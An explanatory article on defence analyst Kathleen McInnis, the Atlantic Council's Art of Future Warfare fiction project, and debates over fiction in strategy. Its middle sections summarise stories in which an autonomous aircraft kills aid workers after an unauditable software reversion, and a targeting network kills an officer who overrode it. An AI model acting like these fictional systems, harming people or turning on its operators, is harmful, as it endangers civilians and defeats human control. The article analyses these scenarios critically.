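# Kathleen McInnis and the Atlantic Council's Art of Future Warfare project

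## McInnis, the project and the search for her stories

Kathleen J. McInnis is an American defence analyst and novelist. From 2015 to 2022 she was a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. The Art of Future Warfare project, which began in 2014, was the Council's programme of fiction, art and writing contests about future conflict. It appears in some accounts as the Art of the Future Project. Its writers wrote about cyberattack, war in space, remote warfare and autonomous weapons.

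The search found no story by McInnis under the project's name, although she seems a natural contributor. Her fellowship overlapped with the project's busiest years, she has published a novel set in the Pentagon, and she has argued in print that strategists need stories. But the project's 2015 anthology has no story by her, she wrote none of the fifteen entries to its 2016 contest on autonomy, and none of her available biographies lists a story for the project. She may still have written one, because the project also published stories elsewhere.

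### McInnis's career

McInnis has spent much of her career working on alliances, particularly NATO. After a bachelor's degree at Towson University in Maryland, she worked from 2001 to 2003 as a researcher in the British House of Commons, covering NATO, the European Union and British-American relations. From 2004 to 2006 she analysed American nuclear strategy and European security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. These dates come from the career summary CSIS (2022) issued when it hired her a second time.

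In 2006 she joined the policy office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff in the Pentagon that prepares defence policy. She worked on NATO's war in Afghanistan, and part of her job was to align American and allied plans. According to WGBH's *Kathleen J. McInnis*, a biography on the Boston public broadcaster's site, she helped prepare American policy for two NATO summits and eight meetings of the alliance's defence ministers. She later moved to stability operations, the military's work of restoring order in a country at war or just out of one. She left in 2009 according to CSIS, but in 2010 according to War on the Rocks' *Kathleen McInnis*, an author page on a national security website, and Towson University's *On My Bookshelf* (2019).

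She then co-founded a consulting firm, Caerus Associates, and did research at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. She next worked for the Congressional Research Service, which supplies the US Congress with policy analysis. There she advised on defence policy, military operations and relations between civilians and the armed forces. She finished a doctorate in war studies at King's College London in 2017 and published a book on why states abandon military coalitions in 2019.

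McInnis held her Atlantic Council fellowship alongside her congressional job. WGBH places her in the Council's Transatlantic Security Initiative, which fits her NATO work. By the spring of 2022 she belonged to Forward Defense, a Council practice concerned with American military power, according to the Atlantic Council's *McInnis featured in Foreign Policy and POLITICO* (2022). August Cole, the novelist who directed the Art of Future Warfare project, has held a fellowship in the same practice. Forward Defense and the Transatlantic Security Initiative are both part of the Council's Scowcroft Center, which ran the project. McInnis therefore had colleagues in common with the project's organisers, but that is not evidence that she wrote for them.

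In April 2022 McInnis returned to CSIS as a senior fellow and director of its Smart Women, Smart Power Initiative, a programme on women in international business and global affairs. She was also teaching courses on creativity and statecraft at Syracuse University. She has since left the directorship. Episode notes for CSIS's podcast *Smart Women, Smart Power* list her as host on 27 August 2025 and as a guest on 24 October, when she looked back on her time as director. CSIS's page for the October episode, *A Fresh Perspective on National Security Policy*, describes her as a former director and a senior fellow, but the wording leaves unclear whether she is still a senior fellow. The German Marshall Fund's outdated page, *Kathleen McInnis*, still lists her as the programme's director. Neither page gives a newer post.

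### The Art of Future Warfare project

Soldiers had used fiction to argue about coming wars long before the Atlantic Council did. In *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* (2020), Liptak goes back to 1871, when a British colonel, George Chesney, published *The Battle of Dorking* to warn against complacency after Germany's performance in the Franco-Prussian War. Liptak also gives the fullest account of how the Council's project started, but he had ties to it. The project reprinted one of his stories, and its director thanked him for advice.

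According to Liptak, Steven Grundman, a fellow at the Council, had the idea in 2013 while watching his son play the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*. Grundman convened a panel on what art might do for the defence industry. The speakers were Cole, the science fiction author David Brin, and Dave Anthony, the game's writer and director. The Atlantic Council says the project began in 2014 and that Cole directed it through 2017. Grundman stayed on as its supervisor, and it was funded through a fellowship supported by the philanthropist George Lund. While running the project, Cole published *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel he wrote with the defence analyst Peter W. Singer about a war between the United States, China and Russia.

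Cole (2015) made part of the case for such a project in its anthology, *War Stories from the Future*, arguing that war is as much art as science, perhaps more so when technology is changing fast. Cole was responding to a growing belief that statistics and models are the best way to understand and win modern wars. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, Grundman quoted the project's mission statement, which described building a community around the intersection of creativity and expectations about the new enemies, disruptive technologies and new ways of fighting in future wars.

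Cole also thanked Barry Pavel, then head of the Scowcroft Center, for making foresight a priority there. Strategic foresight is the structured study of possible futures to make better decisions now. Unlike a forecaster, who predicts one future and is wrong if it doesn't happen, someone practising foresight describes several that could plausibly grow from present trends. They then ask what each would demand and look for plans that would work in more than one. A scenario that never comes true can therefore still be useful if it exposes a weakness that planners had missed.

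General Martin Dempsey made a similar point in his introduction to the anthology. He had just retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the US armed forces. Dempsey wrote that a science fiction writer who predicts events correctly was probably either lucky or too timid. He valued the genre for provoking readers and training what he called "the professional imagination".

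Fiction can enter this work at different stages. Liptak describes a Canadian foresight study of the security environment of 2025, whose scenario reports were too long and complex to be of much use. The Canadian military hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to turn the findings into a novella, *Crisis in Zefra*, that soldiers might read. The novella presented analysis that had already been done, while the Atlantic Council's contests began with fiction and relied on writers to supply the futures.

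Some of those futures centered on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. An unmanned drone is not autonomous if a remote operator chooses each target and fires. People easily confuse unmanned weapons with autonomous ones, as the project's own material sometimes did. Its 2016 contest had "autonomy" in the title, but the call, as Liptak quotes it, asked for stories about "unmanned naval systems".

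The project reached writers mainly through contests it called war-art challenges. One of the first asked for a front-page news report on the outbreak of a future great-power war. Cavanaugh (2015), an army major who entered without success, described the prompt in *Art of Future Warfare*. At a public event on 17 March, Pavel said the project had used the centenary of the First World War to draw out reports of the next one. The Atlantic Council named Nikolas Katsimpras, a fellow at the Hellenic American Leadership Council, as the winner for a story about a cyber war. Another challenge was about conflict in space in the 2090s.

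The anthology came out on 12 November 2015 and was the Council's first collection of fiction. It holds ten stories and three pieces of visual art from the project's first year. The contributors include established novelists such as Ken Liu, Linda Nagata and Brin, and contest entrants such as Katsimpras. That week the Council also appointed Max Brooks, who wrote *World War Z*, as a fellow for the project.

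In 2016 the Council joined the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) in the contest on autonomy. The index of the Council's *Art of Future Warfare* items lists nothing between the end of December 2016 and December 2018, when a report on a design workshop appears. Fiction returned in March 2019 with "Omega", a story by Amir Husain and Cole, so stories were still coming out under the project's name after Cole's time as director had ended.

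### The evidence for a story by McInnis

McInnis's absence from the anthology, the project's best-known book, is not strong evidence that she wrote nothing for the project. The book drew on the project's first year, and she became a fellow only in 2015, so she had little time to write for it. The book also left out some of the work the project published. Liptak, in *Fiction*, records that the project reprinted his story "Fragmented" in November 2015, and Cameron, in *Hipbonegamer on the Art of Future Warfare*, describes a scenario that the project posted as a featured entry in its great-war challenge. Neither is in the collection. In *Future War in Space*, Jones (2015) published a finalist story from the space challenge on War on the Rocks.

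The evidence from the 2016 contest is firmer, though it covers only that contest. Filipoff, in *CIMSEC & Atlantic Council Fiction Contest on Autonomy and Future War*, lists all fifteen submissions with their authors, and McInnis is not among them. The list is complete because the organisers, who had planned to publish only the finalists, decided to run every entry. CIMSEC's editors removed the names for judging and restored them for publication. McInnis was not a judge either. Sally DeBoer, James Hasik and Claude Berube judged the first round, and Cole, Singer and the novelist Larry Bond judged the second.

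No full list of finalists has turned up for the earlier challenges, only the names of a winner, a finalist and a few entrants. The Council's index has no item by McInnis from August to mid-November 2015, or from late April 2016 to March 2019. The search has gaps for the months before August 2015 and from mid-November 2015 to late April 2016.

Her biographies agree with the lists, and none mentions a short story. The most detailed, from WGBH, appeared under her Atlantic Council title, so it would have been an obvious place to include a story for the Council. It lists her novel, *The Heart of War* (2018), and a contribution to *Strategy Strikes Back*, a book on what *Star Wars* can teach about modern conflict. CSIS and the German Marshall Fund list two books, the novel and the study of coalitions. War on the Rocks lists no fiction, though its page dates from before she finished her doctorate.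 An interview about her fiction, The Un-Diplomatic Podcast's *Writing National Security Fiction*, mentions only the novel when introducing her. This evidence is consistent but weak, because short biographies often leave out short stories.

McInnis's own remarks are stronger evidence. In *Kathleen J. McInnis's "The Heart of War"* (2018), a September piece about casting an imagined film of the novel, she called the book "my first real work of fiction" and explained that her career had only ever required analytic writing. A month later, in *What is Kathleen J. McInnis reading?* (2018), she wrote that the vast majority of her work so far had been nonfiction. She might have put this differently if she had published a story with the project between 2015 and 2017. But she may not have counted a short piece as a "real" work of fiction, and neither remark covers anything she wrote afterwards.

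CIMSEC and the US Naval Institute later ran a separate fiction contest that drew 122 submissions. Filipoff, in *Fiction Contest Week Concludes on CIMSEC*, lists the judges as Cole, Bond, Singer, David Weber, Ward Carroll and "Kathleen McGinnis". This may be a misspelling of McInnis, since three of the other judges had judged the 2016 final and she had some standing as a defence novelist by then. Nothing confirms this, and the Atlantic Council was not a partner in the contest. Even if she was a judge, that would show her interest in the form but not that she had written a story herself.

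If she did write for the project, a record of it is most likely to be on the project's former website, the Council's expert page on her, or her personal website, which Post Hill Press' *Kathleen J. McInnis* lists. The lists and biographies above do not replace these sources. Until a title or text is found, there are no story details to attribute to her.

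## How the project used stories to explore autonomy and AI

### The project's case for fiction

When the Atlantic Council launched the Art of Future Warfare project in November 2014, August Cole said that war and technology were changing faster than the American national security community could adapt. He wanted new voices to challenge its assumptions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Atlantic Council Announces New Art of Future Warfare Project* (2014), the Council also wanted writers, illustrators and directors to have a valued place in the defence establishment's planning.

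The project's mission statement is about applying creativity to new enemies and technologies, but it doesn't explain why a story would do this better than a report. Dempsey's introduction to Cole's anthology comes closer to explaining this. He compared science fiction to a mental laboratory where readers can consider a new problem before they meet it in real life. He listed autonomous warfare among a few things that had been fiction a few decades earlier and were starting to appear, and he wanted readers to think about the ethics of such weapons as well as their tactical uses. He also told readers to wrestle with each conclusion and refute it if they could, rather than accept it on trust.

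Grundman, the project's supervisor, connected the stories to the Third Offset, the Pentagon's mid-2010s plan to keep its military lead through autonomy and human-machine teams. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's strengths, such as larger numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, listed the Third Offset's building blocks as learning machines, automated systems, machine-assisted human operations, human-machine combat teams and autonomous weapons.

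In his essay for the Atlantic Council, Grundman wrote that the anthology depicted all five, but he was more interested in the trouble they caused the characters. Remote weapons kept soldiers safe but left them isolated, and fast computers helped people decide without sparing them the consequences. He quoted the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. Grundman was promoting his own project's book, and he gave no example of a planner who had changed a decision because of it.

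Linda Nagata's "Codename: Delphi", one of the stories he had in mind, shows what fiction can add to a policy paper. Karin Larsen sits in a control room five thousand miles from a war and guides three infantry lieutenants using video from small drones. A paper could recommend one handler for three squads and calculate the saving in staff, but Nagata shows what happens when all three squads need Karin on the same night. One lieutenant is hurrying towards a tripwire, another has a wounded soldier and a helicopter at least forty minutes away, and the third is waiting to ambush a truck. An AI also watches the video, but Karin is the one who spots the tripwire.

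Cole later promoted a stricter form of this writing under the name FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. FICINT, also called useful fiction, builds stories on research about real trends. In 2020, Cole and Singer set out rules for it in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*. Every technology must already exist or be in development. The setting should be no more than a generation or two away, the characters should act as real people would, and plans should go wrong as they do in war. Writers should also cite their sources, as Cole and Singer did in the endnotes to *Ghost Fleet*.

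Some of the project's own fiction would fail this test. In Alec Meden's "From a Remove", the first story in the anthology, someone has hacked an interstellar probe so that it turns round in deep space and, decades later, hits Lagos at seven-tenths of the speed of light, destroying the city.

Cole and Singer argue that a character can lead readers through a subject they know nothing about, and that emotion moves people to act where a briefing may not. They also think people are more likely to finish and recommend a story. One of their examples is the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which feared that officials would ignore its 182-page report on cybersecurity. Many of the report's intended readers worked in Congress, and the commission opened it with a short story about a congressional staffer who has to write new laws after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington.

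In another example, Cole and Singer describe an admiral who stayed up late reading *Ghost Fleet* and told another admiral that an endnote backed up one of the novel's nightmare scenarios, which affected his own programme. They say this eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. The anecdote is plausible, but they name neither admiral, and they write such fiction on commission.

### The 2016 contest on autonomy

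The project also took its methods to serving troops. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MARINE CORPS WARFIGHTING LAB SCIENCE FICTION FUTURES WORKSHOP* invited "creative, uniformed service members" to spend a day in February 2016 with Cole, Max Brooks and the novelist Charles E. Gannon to improve the Corps' understanding of the future.

Later that year the project and CIMSEC ran their contest on autonomy. In *CIMSEC & Atlantic Council Fiction Contest Winners*, Cole described the subject as the future of artificial intelligence and naval warfare. The organisers gave writers "creative cues", including a passage from *The Ionian Mission*, Patrick O'Brian's novel about the Royal Navy in the Napoleonic Wars, and a report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The novel suits the subject because a captain in O'Brian's navy might be weeks away from any superior who could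 approve a decision. For a 2015 contest on the aftermath of war, the Council said it meant such cues to inspire authors and not to limit them, according to Gizmodo's *'After The War' Story Contest Seeks To Imagine Post-War Futures*.

Filipoff explains that the three first-round judges divided the fifteen entries among themselves, read them without the writers' names, and each put forward two. A single judge therefore decided whether an entry reached the final. This should have produced six finalists, but Cole counts five. The final judges unanimously chose Tim McGeehan's "The JAGMAN Cometh", which won $500. Hal Wilson's "The Cod Squad", about a makeshift naval force and its AI, came second and won $250.

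### Three stories about who decides

McGeehan, a US Navy officer, wrote his story as an official memo. In it, an unnamed captain investigates how an autonomous aircraft killed 26 medical aid workers on 29 March 2025. The JAGMAN, the navy's legal manual, sets the rules for such investigations.

In McGeehan's story, the aircraft Snakehead 573 is looking for people on a list of enemies whom American forces have orders to attack at once. A piloted jet has already wounded one of them, and his comrades are driving him to a warehouse that aid workers have been using as a clinic for less than a month. The mission commander allows Snakehead to attack without asking if an image gives at least a 95 per cent probability that it has found the right man. Otherwise, it must request permission.

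As the car enters the city, the probability is 90 per cent, and Snakehead sends the commander a request to fire. He doesn't answer because he is busy moving another drone to get video of a bombed mosque for his superiors. Snakehead holds fire and requests better information from a network of ground robots, fixed sensors and small drones. One of those drones scans the man's face as his comrades carry him into the clinic. The probability rises to 99.2 per cent, and Snakehead fires.

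This sequence illustrates two terms often used in arguments about autonomous weapons. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it, but it can attack without approval. McGeehan's commander is in the loop below 95 per cent and on the loop above it. The approval requirement works at first, because nobody approves the shot and Snakehead doesn't fire. Then a sharper picture raises the figure above 95 per cent, and the decision passes to Snakehead while the commander is looking at something else.

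Snakehead has found the right man, but the commander's threshold covered only his identity. The network had made the fatal mistake of classing the clinic as a command post because of its antennas, radio traffic and frequent vehicles. According to the contractor that developed the software, the current version would have recognised the Red Crescent flag outside. But routine maintenance had accidentally restored an older version, which the contractor had trained on data from Latin America. Armed groups there had hidden weapons and drug laboratories behind Red Cross flags, so the software might have learned to treat any red and white flag as a trick. The captain can't confirm this, because nobody can audit that part of what the software learned.

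The captain clears the commander of negligence and points out that a lower threshold would have saved lives, since Snakehead would have hit the car before it reached the clinic. That is true in McGeehan's story, but it is a poor argument for lower thresholds in general, because an aircraft that fires at 90 per cent will also hit more of the wrong cars. The captain argues more convincingly that commanders who decide in advance when a machine must consult them get a false sense of control, because those moments may never come. The captain still recommends recording the deaths as a system malfunction, although the investigation also found a distracted commander, pressure from above and badly timed maintenance.

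Singer, one of the final judges, said he could see this happening in the real world and that the story could be useful in teaching. McGeehan's date has now passed, and countries have not yet agreed on binding international rules specifically for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports, and the conference settled on "elaborate".

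O'Connor, who was a navy supply officer, imagines people and machines working together far more successfully in *Operation ALTRUISTIC CENTAUR*. His characters call a human-machine team a "centaur". An earthquake hits an island China claims in the South China Sea. After a network attack cuts the island's communications, China closes the surrounding sea and airspace and drops a swarm of small drones. The only American unit nearby consists of Captain Ellis of the Marines, his gunnery sergeant, ten amphibious scout robots and two control vehicles.

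Ellis explains to a journalist, Wallis Barnes, how the Marines kept China out. They broke into the swarm's base stations, took control of the drones and used them to convince the Chinese that American forces covered the island. China sent two soldiers to check. The Marines lured them onto a mine that disabled their equipment with an electromagnetic pulse, then handed them to the local police. Airships later delivered rescue robots and drones carrying food.

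Ellis and the sergeant make the decisions on the island, while their robots scout, stand guard and mark out a landing field. O'Connor is vaguer about who controls the shooting at sea. When Chinese drones dive at the ship carrying the Marines, its uncrewed escorts open fire, and Barnes never says whether a person gave the order. The story makes the useful point that an enemy who breaks into a swarm's network may get the weapons as well. But Ellis covers the break-in, on which the whole plot depends, in a few sentences, and explains little beyond saying that the swarm "was not a very robust one".

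In "ANTFARM", Cole's own story in the anthology, a 2028 treaty has banned military AI, so the United States has thousands of civilians at home check targets through a network code-named CLOUD NINE. They know the people of Yemen from their wedding pictures and selfies. Captain Aaron Fung flies overhead in a converted Boeing 767 whose 3-D printers make weapons to order. The plane mostly flies itself, and Fung feels a wave of chemically induced calm when the crowd approves a target. The plane also has an AI on board, and Cole doesn't explain how it got around the ban.

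In the first strike, which goes to plan, 8,453 people assess the target, CLOUD NINE gives it a reliability score of 89.2 per cent, and a swarm of bladed drones kills a sentry and the people asleep inside the building. The drones need no instructions after launch.

Then two Marines on the ground face a convoy with light weapons, anti-tank rockets and strike drones. The Marines see a threat, but the crowd sees a wedding party. The score falls below 8 per cent, and the rules forbid Fung to fire. He may lock the crowd out only if the system has failed, been damaged or been compromised. He acts as if that had happened and attacks. CLOUD NINE then orders its own strike on Fung, with a score of 100 per cent, and the network flies his plane into a swarm of drones it has just released.

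Cole leaves it uncertain who was right about the convoy. Fung believes he did the right thing by saving the Marines, yet he too thinks of the people he killed as a wedding party. Cole's story has plenty of the human approval that was missing at the crucial moment in McGeehan's, but it comes from anonymous strangers who can kill an officer for overruling them. A rule requiring a human to approve each attack does not settle who that human is, how much they know or who can hold them to account.

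### Jacobsen's criticism and the reply

Hipple's *Autonomous War*, another story from the 2016 contest, might leave readers wanting less human control, nearly the opposite of the lesson in McGeehan's memo. In it, a two-legged robot has an enemy soldier in its sights but must wait for an officer to approve the shot. The soldier has just killed that officer, and he destroys the robot before the request can pass to someone else. The soldier's side wins with humans in the field and an AI in command. CIMSEC published the story but kept it out of the judging because Hipple was a former president of the organisation. Both writers invented their events, so neither story is evidence about which arrangement is safer.

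Mark Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel at Air University, the service's centre for military education, raised a broader problem in 2023. He is probably the Mark Jacobsen who was a finalist in the CIMSEC contest. His *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* reviewed three novels about a war between the United States and China: *Ghost Fleet*, *2034* and *White Sun War*. He thinks such books stretch the imagination and draw attention to real risks, but also contain theories of war that readers may absorb without noticing. Their authors deny that they are making predictions, yet often hope to influence policy, and he wants readers to examine their ideas as closely as they would nonfiction.

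*Ghost Fleet* worries Jacobsen partly because it was so successful that numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read it. He finds its Chinese occupation of Hawaii outlandish. A vague "Directorate" has replaced the Communist Party, which lets the authors avoid the party's actual aims, and the risk of nuclear war hardly comes up. The novel ends when a round from an electromagnetic railgun hits a decisive target, as though a good enough weapon could end such a war. Jacobsen also criticizes the "cyber magic" in all three novels and the "autonomy magic" in *White Sun War*, where machines achieve far more than he expected real ones to achieve in the near future.

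O'Connor's story has similar weaknesses. The swarm is hijacked by cyber magic, which breaks Cole and Singer's rule that fictional hackers must exploit a weakness researchers have already exposed. No character mentions the danger of escalation, even though two nuclear powers are already shooting at each other. McGeehan's story is stronger because readers can test its premises. An engineer could check whether a real system might revert to old software, or whether its threshold accounts for who is near the target.

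In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) responded to a related charge from an unnamed American military professor, who had called them techno-optimists who thought technology decided wars and neglected the human side. They replied that the professor had misread the book and that they had tried to show the opposite, that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. They were also sceptical of promises that AI will lift the fog of war, because AI systems have flaws that adversaries are learning to exploit.

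Their reply fits the beginning of the novel, in which American forces suffer partly because they rely on advanced technology that doesn't work as intended. It fits the ending less well, because the railgun still turns the tide of a key battle. In the same interview, Singer and Cole also complain that the navy gave up its railgun programme too early. They don't discuss nuclear escalation or whether an invasion of Hawaii is plausible. When the interviewer asks what hasn't developed as they anticipated, they talk about subjects they lacked room for, such as information warfare, and name no failed prediction.

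They also said they had used the method with more than 60 partners, including every US military service, and that it had helped make the case for billion-dollar investments that would not otherwise have won approval. If they are right, Jacobsen's demand for scrutiny applies more strongly to commissioned stories than to novels. Officials who use a story to justify spending on that scale should check its assumptions as they would those in any other budget request.

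## McInnis's case for fiction in strategy

McInnis thinks fiction is useful because no research method constrains it, which leaves readers free to ask what the facts mean. Cole and Singer, by contrast, want stories built on research, with technology that readers can check in the endnotes. McInnis put her case to strategists in "Strategists Have Forgotten the Power of Stories", published in *Foreign Policy* on 19 May 2020, after trying out versions of it since 2014.

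### The 2020 essay

The essay is about wicked problems. People can't agree on how to define such a problem, every attempt to solve it changes it, and nobody can say for certain when it is over. Planners can calculate how many ships an invasion needs, but whether the population will accept a new government afterwards is a wicked problem.

McInnis argues that heavily quantitative approaches are not enough for wicked problems in international security, according to the Atlantic Council's *McInnis writes article on strategy and the arts in Foreign Policy*. She calls this kind of reasoning logos, a Greek word, and pairs it with mythos, meaning creative instinct and intuition. She argues that decision-makers also need mythos to avoid failures of imagination and develop strategies that work. A model can compare the possibilities its designers gave it, but more calculation won't add one they never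 thought of. McInnis still wants strategists to calculate, since she says victory comes from "holistic thinking".

McInnis also thinks creativity and intuition are essential to coup d'oeil (French for "glance"), the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. She says this is why people speak of the art of war.

One of her examples is the Trojan War. The audio service Curio quotes her as writing that the war's "long shadow" is a reminder that creative methods are "essential components of the national security and foreign-policy toolkit". COVID-19 was then a few months old, and she thought leaders would need every tool they had.

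The wooden horse, which the quotation doesn't mention, is the part of the legend that best fits her argument. After failing for years to take the city by force, the Greeks got in with a trick that the Trojans hadn't imagined. But the horse is also a warning about stories. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the Trojans bring it inside largely because a captured Greek, Sinon, tells them a moving but false tale about why his army left it behind. The legend also isn't evidence that imaginative commanders win wars, since poets decided how this one ended.

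### Her columns of 2014

In the spring of 2014 McInnis was editing "Art of War", a War on the Rocks series about what the arts could teach people about statecraft. The series' introduction (War on the Rocks, 2014), probably written by her, traces the idea to the American military's counterinsurgency manual for Iraq. The manual gave commanders paradoxes to think about, such as "the more force you use, the less secure you may be". The introduction compares these to koans, the puzzles that Zen teachers use to push students beyond logic. It also cites Karen Armstrong, a historian of religion, on how people have used myths since prehistory to understand who they are and where they fit in the world. This is close to what McInnis later called mythos.

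In the first *Art of War* column, McInnis (2014) wrote that stories offer a "methodologically unbound space" for interpreting facts. She applied this idea to *Oculus*, a horror film that had opened a week earlier. Its heroine, Kaylie, believes a haunted mirror destroyed her family. She spends years planning an experiment to prove it, with several cameras, food and water, and backup lighting. But the mirror distorts what she sees, and she ends up destroying the people she loves.

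McInnis compares Kaylie to the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She argues that terrorism is a tactic, so a war against it gave the armed forces an objective they could never achieve. American troops then understood Iraq and Afghanistan through their own assumptions, while people in local feuds used the troops and Pakistani agents manipulated what the troops saw.

Her next column, *Afghanistan and the Colonel Kurtz Effect* (McInnis, 2014), is more directly about numbers. It compares Jim Gant, an American Special Forces major, with Kurtz, a colonial trading company's agent in Joseph Conrad's novella *Heart of Darkness*. The company judges Kurtz by how much ivory he sends down the Congo. He sends more than anyone else, and he lives surrounded by heads on pikes. Gant won over Afghans in his area and pushed back the insurgents, but he also broke rules, for instance by having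 his future wife, the reporter Ann Scott Tyson, live with him illegally in a war zone. In her book about Gant, Tyson asks whether his success by the measures he was given justified how he achieved it, and McInnis takes up that question.

She points out that a measure can change the behaviour it is meant to record. If headquarters asks a unit every week how many shuras, or local meetings, it has held, the unit will probably hold more of them, whether or not they win anyone over. McGeehan's story about the autonomous aircraft centres on a similar mistake, because the commander's threshold covers only the target's identity. McInnis was writing about people and doesn't extend the argument to machines.

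In November 2014, War on the Rocks announced a partnership with the Art of Future Warfare project and told readers to follow it on the site's "Art of War" blog. This is the closest documented link between McInnis's own work on fiction and the project. But the announcement doesn't mention her, and there is no evidence that she was still editing the series by then.

The announcement appeared above *America's Overlooked Strategic Asset*, an article by the project's director, Cole (2014), that makes an argument similar to McInnis's. Cole wrote that much of the policy world reasons down from a general idea, while many of the best storytellers start with details and build outward.

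### Whether fiction improves decisions

McInnis's columns give good reasons to distrust numbers used alone, but weaker reasons to think that fiction is the remedy. Her point about shuras, for example, doesn't depend on Conrad. She supports it by quoting the counterinsurgency expert David Kilcullen, who had observed that organisations manage what they measure. She also cites Ben Connable of the research organisation RAND, who questioned whether local measures add up to a picture of a whole campaign. Conrad makes the danger memorable, but analysts had already identified it through ordinary analysis.

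McInnis used *Oculus* to look back at decisions more than a decade old, and she acknowledges the advantage of hindsight. Someone who had supported the wars could watch the same film and conclude that Kaylie should have smashed the mirror at once. McInnis ends by asking whether Kaylie should have left the mirror alone, and says there are no good answers.

It is harder to show that reading the right story beforehand would have helped a planner decide better, and neither column gives an example of this happening. The 2020 essay also uses historical examples, but these can't settle the question alone, because a general who loved literature may have won for other reasons.

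The same difficulty affects an essay that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) promoted a month before McInnis's appeared. It argues that fiction helps policymakers understand how other people think, and so respond better to a crisis. That is plausible, but officials who read Tolstoy may already have been unusually thoughtful. A fairer test would be to give two groups of planners the same briefing, give one group a story as well, and have judges compare the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

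Writing a story may also help in a different way from reading one. A writer has to decide what each character wants and what happens next, and may find a gap in a plan that a reader would miss. McInnis has drawn on her experience of both to argue for fiction, but has not separated their benefits.

The Strategy Bridge's *Ozymandias in the Situation Room* (2022) compares storytelling with red teaming, in which colleagues look for holes in a plan by thinking as an opponent would. It argues that red teaming lacks the context of a narrative, so it doesn't get strategists to see past their own point of view. But it also notes that people tend to accept stories as true. A story that helps planners imagine an adversary could therefore leave them with false beliefs about it. Jacobsen had much the same worry about novels of war with China.

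McInnis has also taught the subject in her courses on creativity and statecraft at Syracuse University. No syllabus has been found that shows whether her students read fiction, write it or both, or how she judges whether it has helped them.

### *The Heart of War*

McInnis's only traceable work of fiction is her 2018 novel, *The Heart of War: Misadventures in the Pentagon*. In *What is Kathleen J. McInnis reading?* she said she had turned to fiction as the world grew more complex, to understand it in a "non-methodologically bound way". She had used almost the same phrase about stories four years earlier. She wanted the novel to explain the "often-wacky" way the United States handles national security.

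McInnis told Towson University in 2019 that she had never written fiction before the novel, and that Stephen King's *On Writing* had made her feel she could. If that is literally true, she did not write a story for the Art of Future Warfare project before she began the book, though she could have written one while working on it.

The novel's narrator, Heather Reilly, has been an antiwar activist since her brother died fighting the Taliban. She has a new doctorate and a lot of student debt, so she takes a Pentagon job working on a peace plan for Afghanistan. The job disappears on her first day, and she moves to an office dealing with Russian aggression, where she works under the terrifying Ariane Fletcher and has to help build a coalition that includes Moldova. Two of her memos, one on Moldova and one on Afghanistan, bring her to the attention of the Secretary of Defense and then of a powerful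 senator. By the end she has a senior post and is in Afghanistan on a peace mission with her new love interest, an army colonel whose life her brother had saved.

Acolytes of War's *Inside the Puzzle Palace*, a critical review by a former army officer, explains how the Moldova plan gains support. Reilly finds it laughable at first. As it passes between Pentagon offices, the State Department and foreign allies, it starts to look like a workable way to counter Russia, and ambitious officials also find it useful for their careers. In this Pentagon, a good idea succeeds only if powerful people fight for it. The reviewer thinks McInnis gets this mostly right. A formal account of the Pentagon could easily leave this out, since a chart of who has to approve a memo doesn't show what each of them hopes to gain.

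Steve Leonard, a former army strategist, reviewed the novel warmly for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He found the setting accurate and the dialogue "disturbingly reminiscent" of real office talk, and thought the book read more like a memoir than fiction. According to his biography there, he is a frequent contributor to the Art of Future Warfare project, so at least one of its writers knew McInnis's fiction. He doesn't mention any work she did for the project.

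Rachel Webb, a policy analyst at a defence contractor, was nearly as positive in *Murphy’s Law and Learning to Love the Pentagon* (2018). She wrote that she would like to give the book to every young employee joining her contract. She thought it captured how hard it is to get policy done, and how civilians may face the moral question of working for the military only after they have started. Her one reservation was about Reilly's love life, which goes from a vegan fiancé across the country to a one-night stand with a navy commander.

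The Acolytes of War reviewer was more troubled that Reilly arrives as a sceptic but comes to see the bureaucracy as a sensible system of checks, staffed by "the best and the brightest". The reviewer could hardly believe that McInnis used that phrase without irony, since it is best known as the title of David Halberstam's book about the brilliant officials who took the United States into the Vietnam War. The reviewer also noticed that White House orders barely affect decisions in the novel, and found its messages "mixed or confusing". A reader who already distrusted Washington could take the book as proof that insiders run defence out of public view, the opposite of what McInnis intended. Strategists who learn from stories could draw unintended lessons in the same way.

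### The contests and her statements on AI

None of these reviewers mentions AI or autonomous weapons. McInnis may have encountered both as a contest judge, if she is the "Kathleen McGinnis" on the panel for the CIMSEC and US Naval Institute contest that drew 122 entries. The stories CIMSEC published from it included one about a fully autonomous submarine and another about an AI that replaces a navy co-pilot. Filipoff lists the same six judges for another contest by the two organisations, again spelling the name "McGinnis". The repetition makes a misspelling a little less likely, although CIMSEC could have copied the list. Neither announcement says where McGinnis works, so her identity remains unconfirmed.

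No statement by McInnis on military AI or autonomous weapons has turned up. She comes closest as host of the *Smart Women, Smart Power* podcast. In CSIS's *The Murky World of Deepfakes* (2024), she talked to Di Cooke about Cooke's study "As Good as a Coin Toss" and ways to counter fake media used as a weapon. In CSIS's *To Infinity and Beyond* (December 2024), she and Lauren Bedula interviewed Ashley Pilipiszyn about joining OpenAI in its early days and the space race between the United States and China. CSIS's descriptions of the two episodes don't include McInnis's own opinions.

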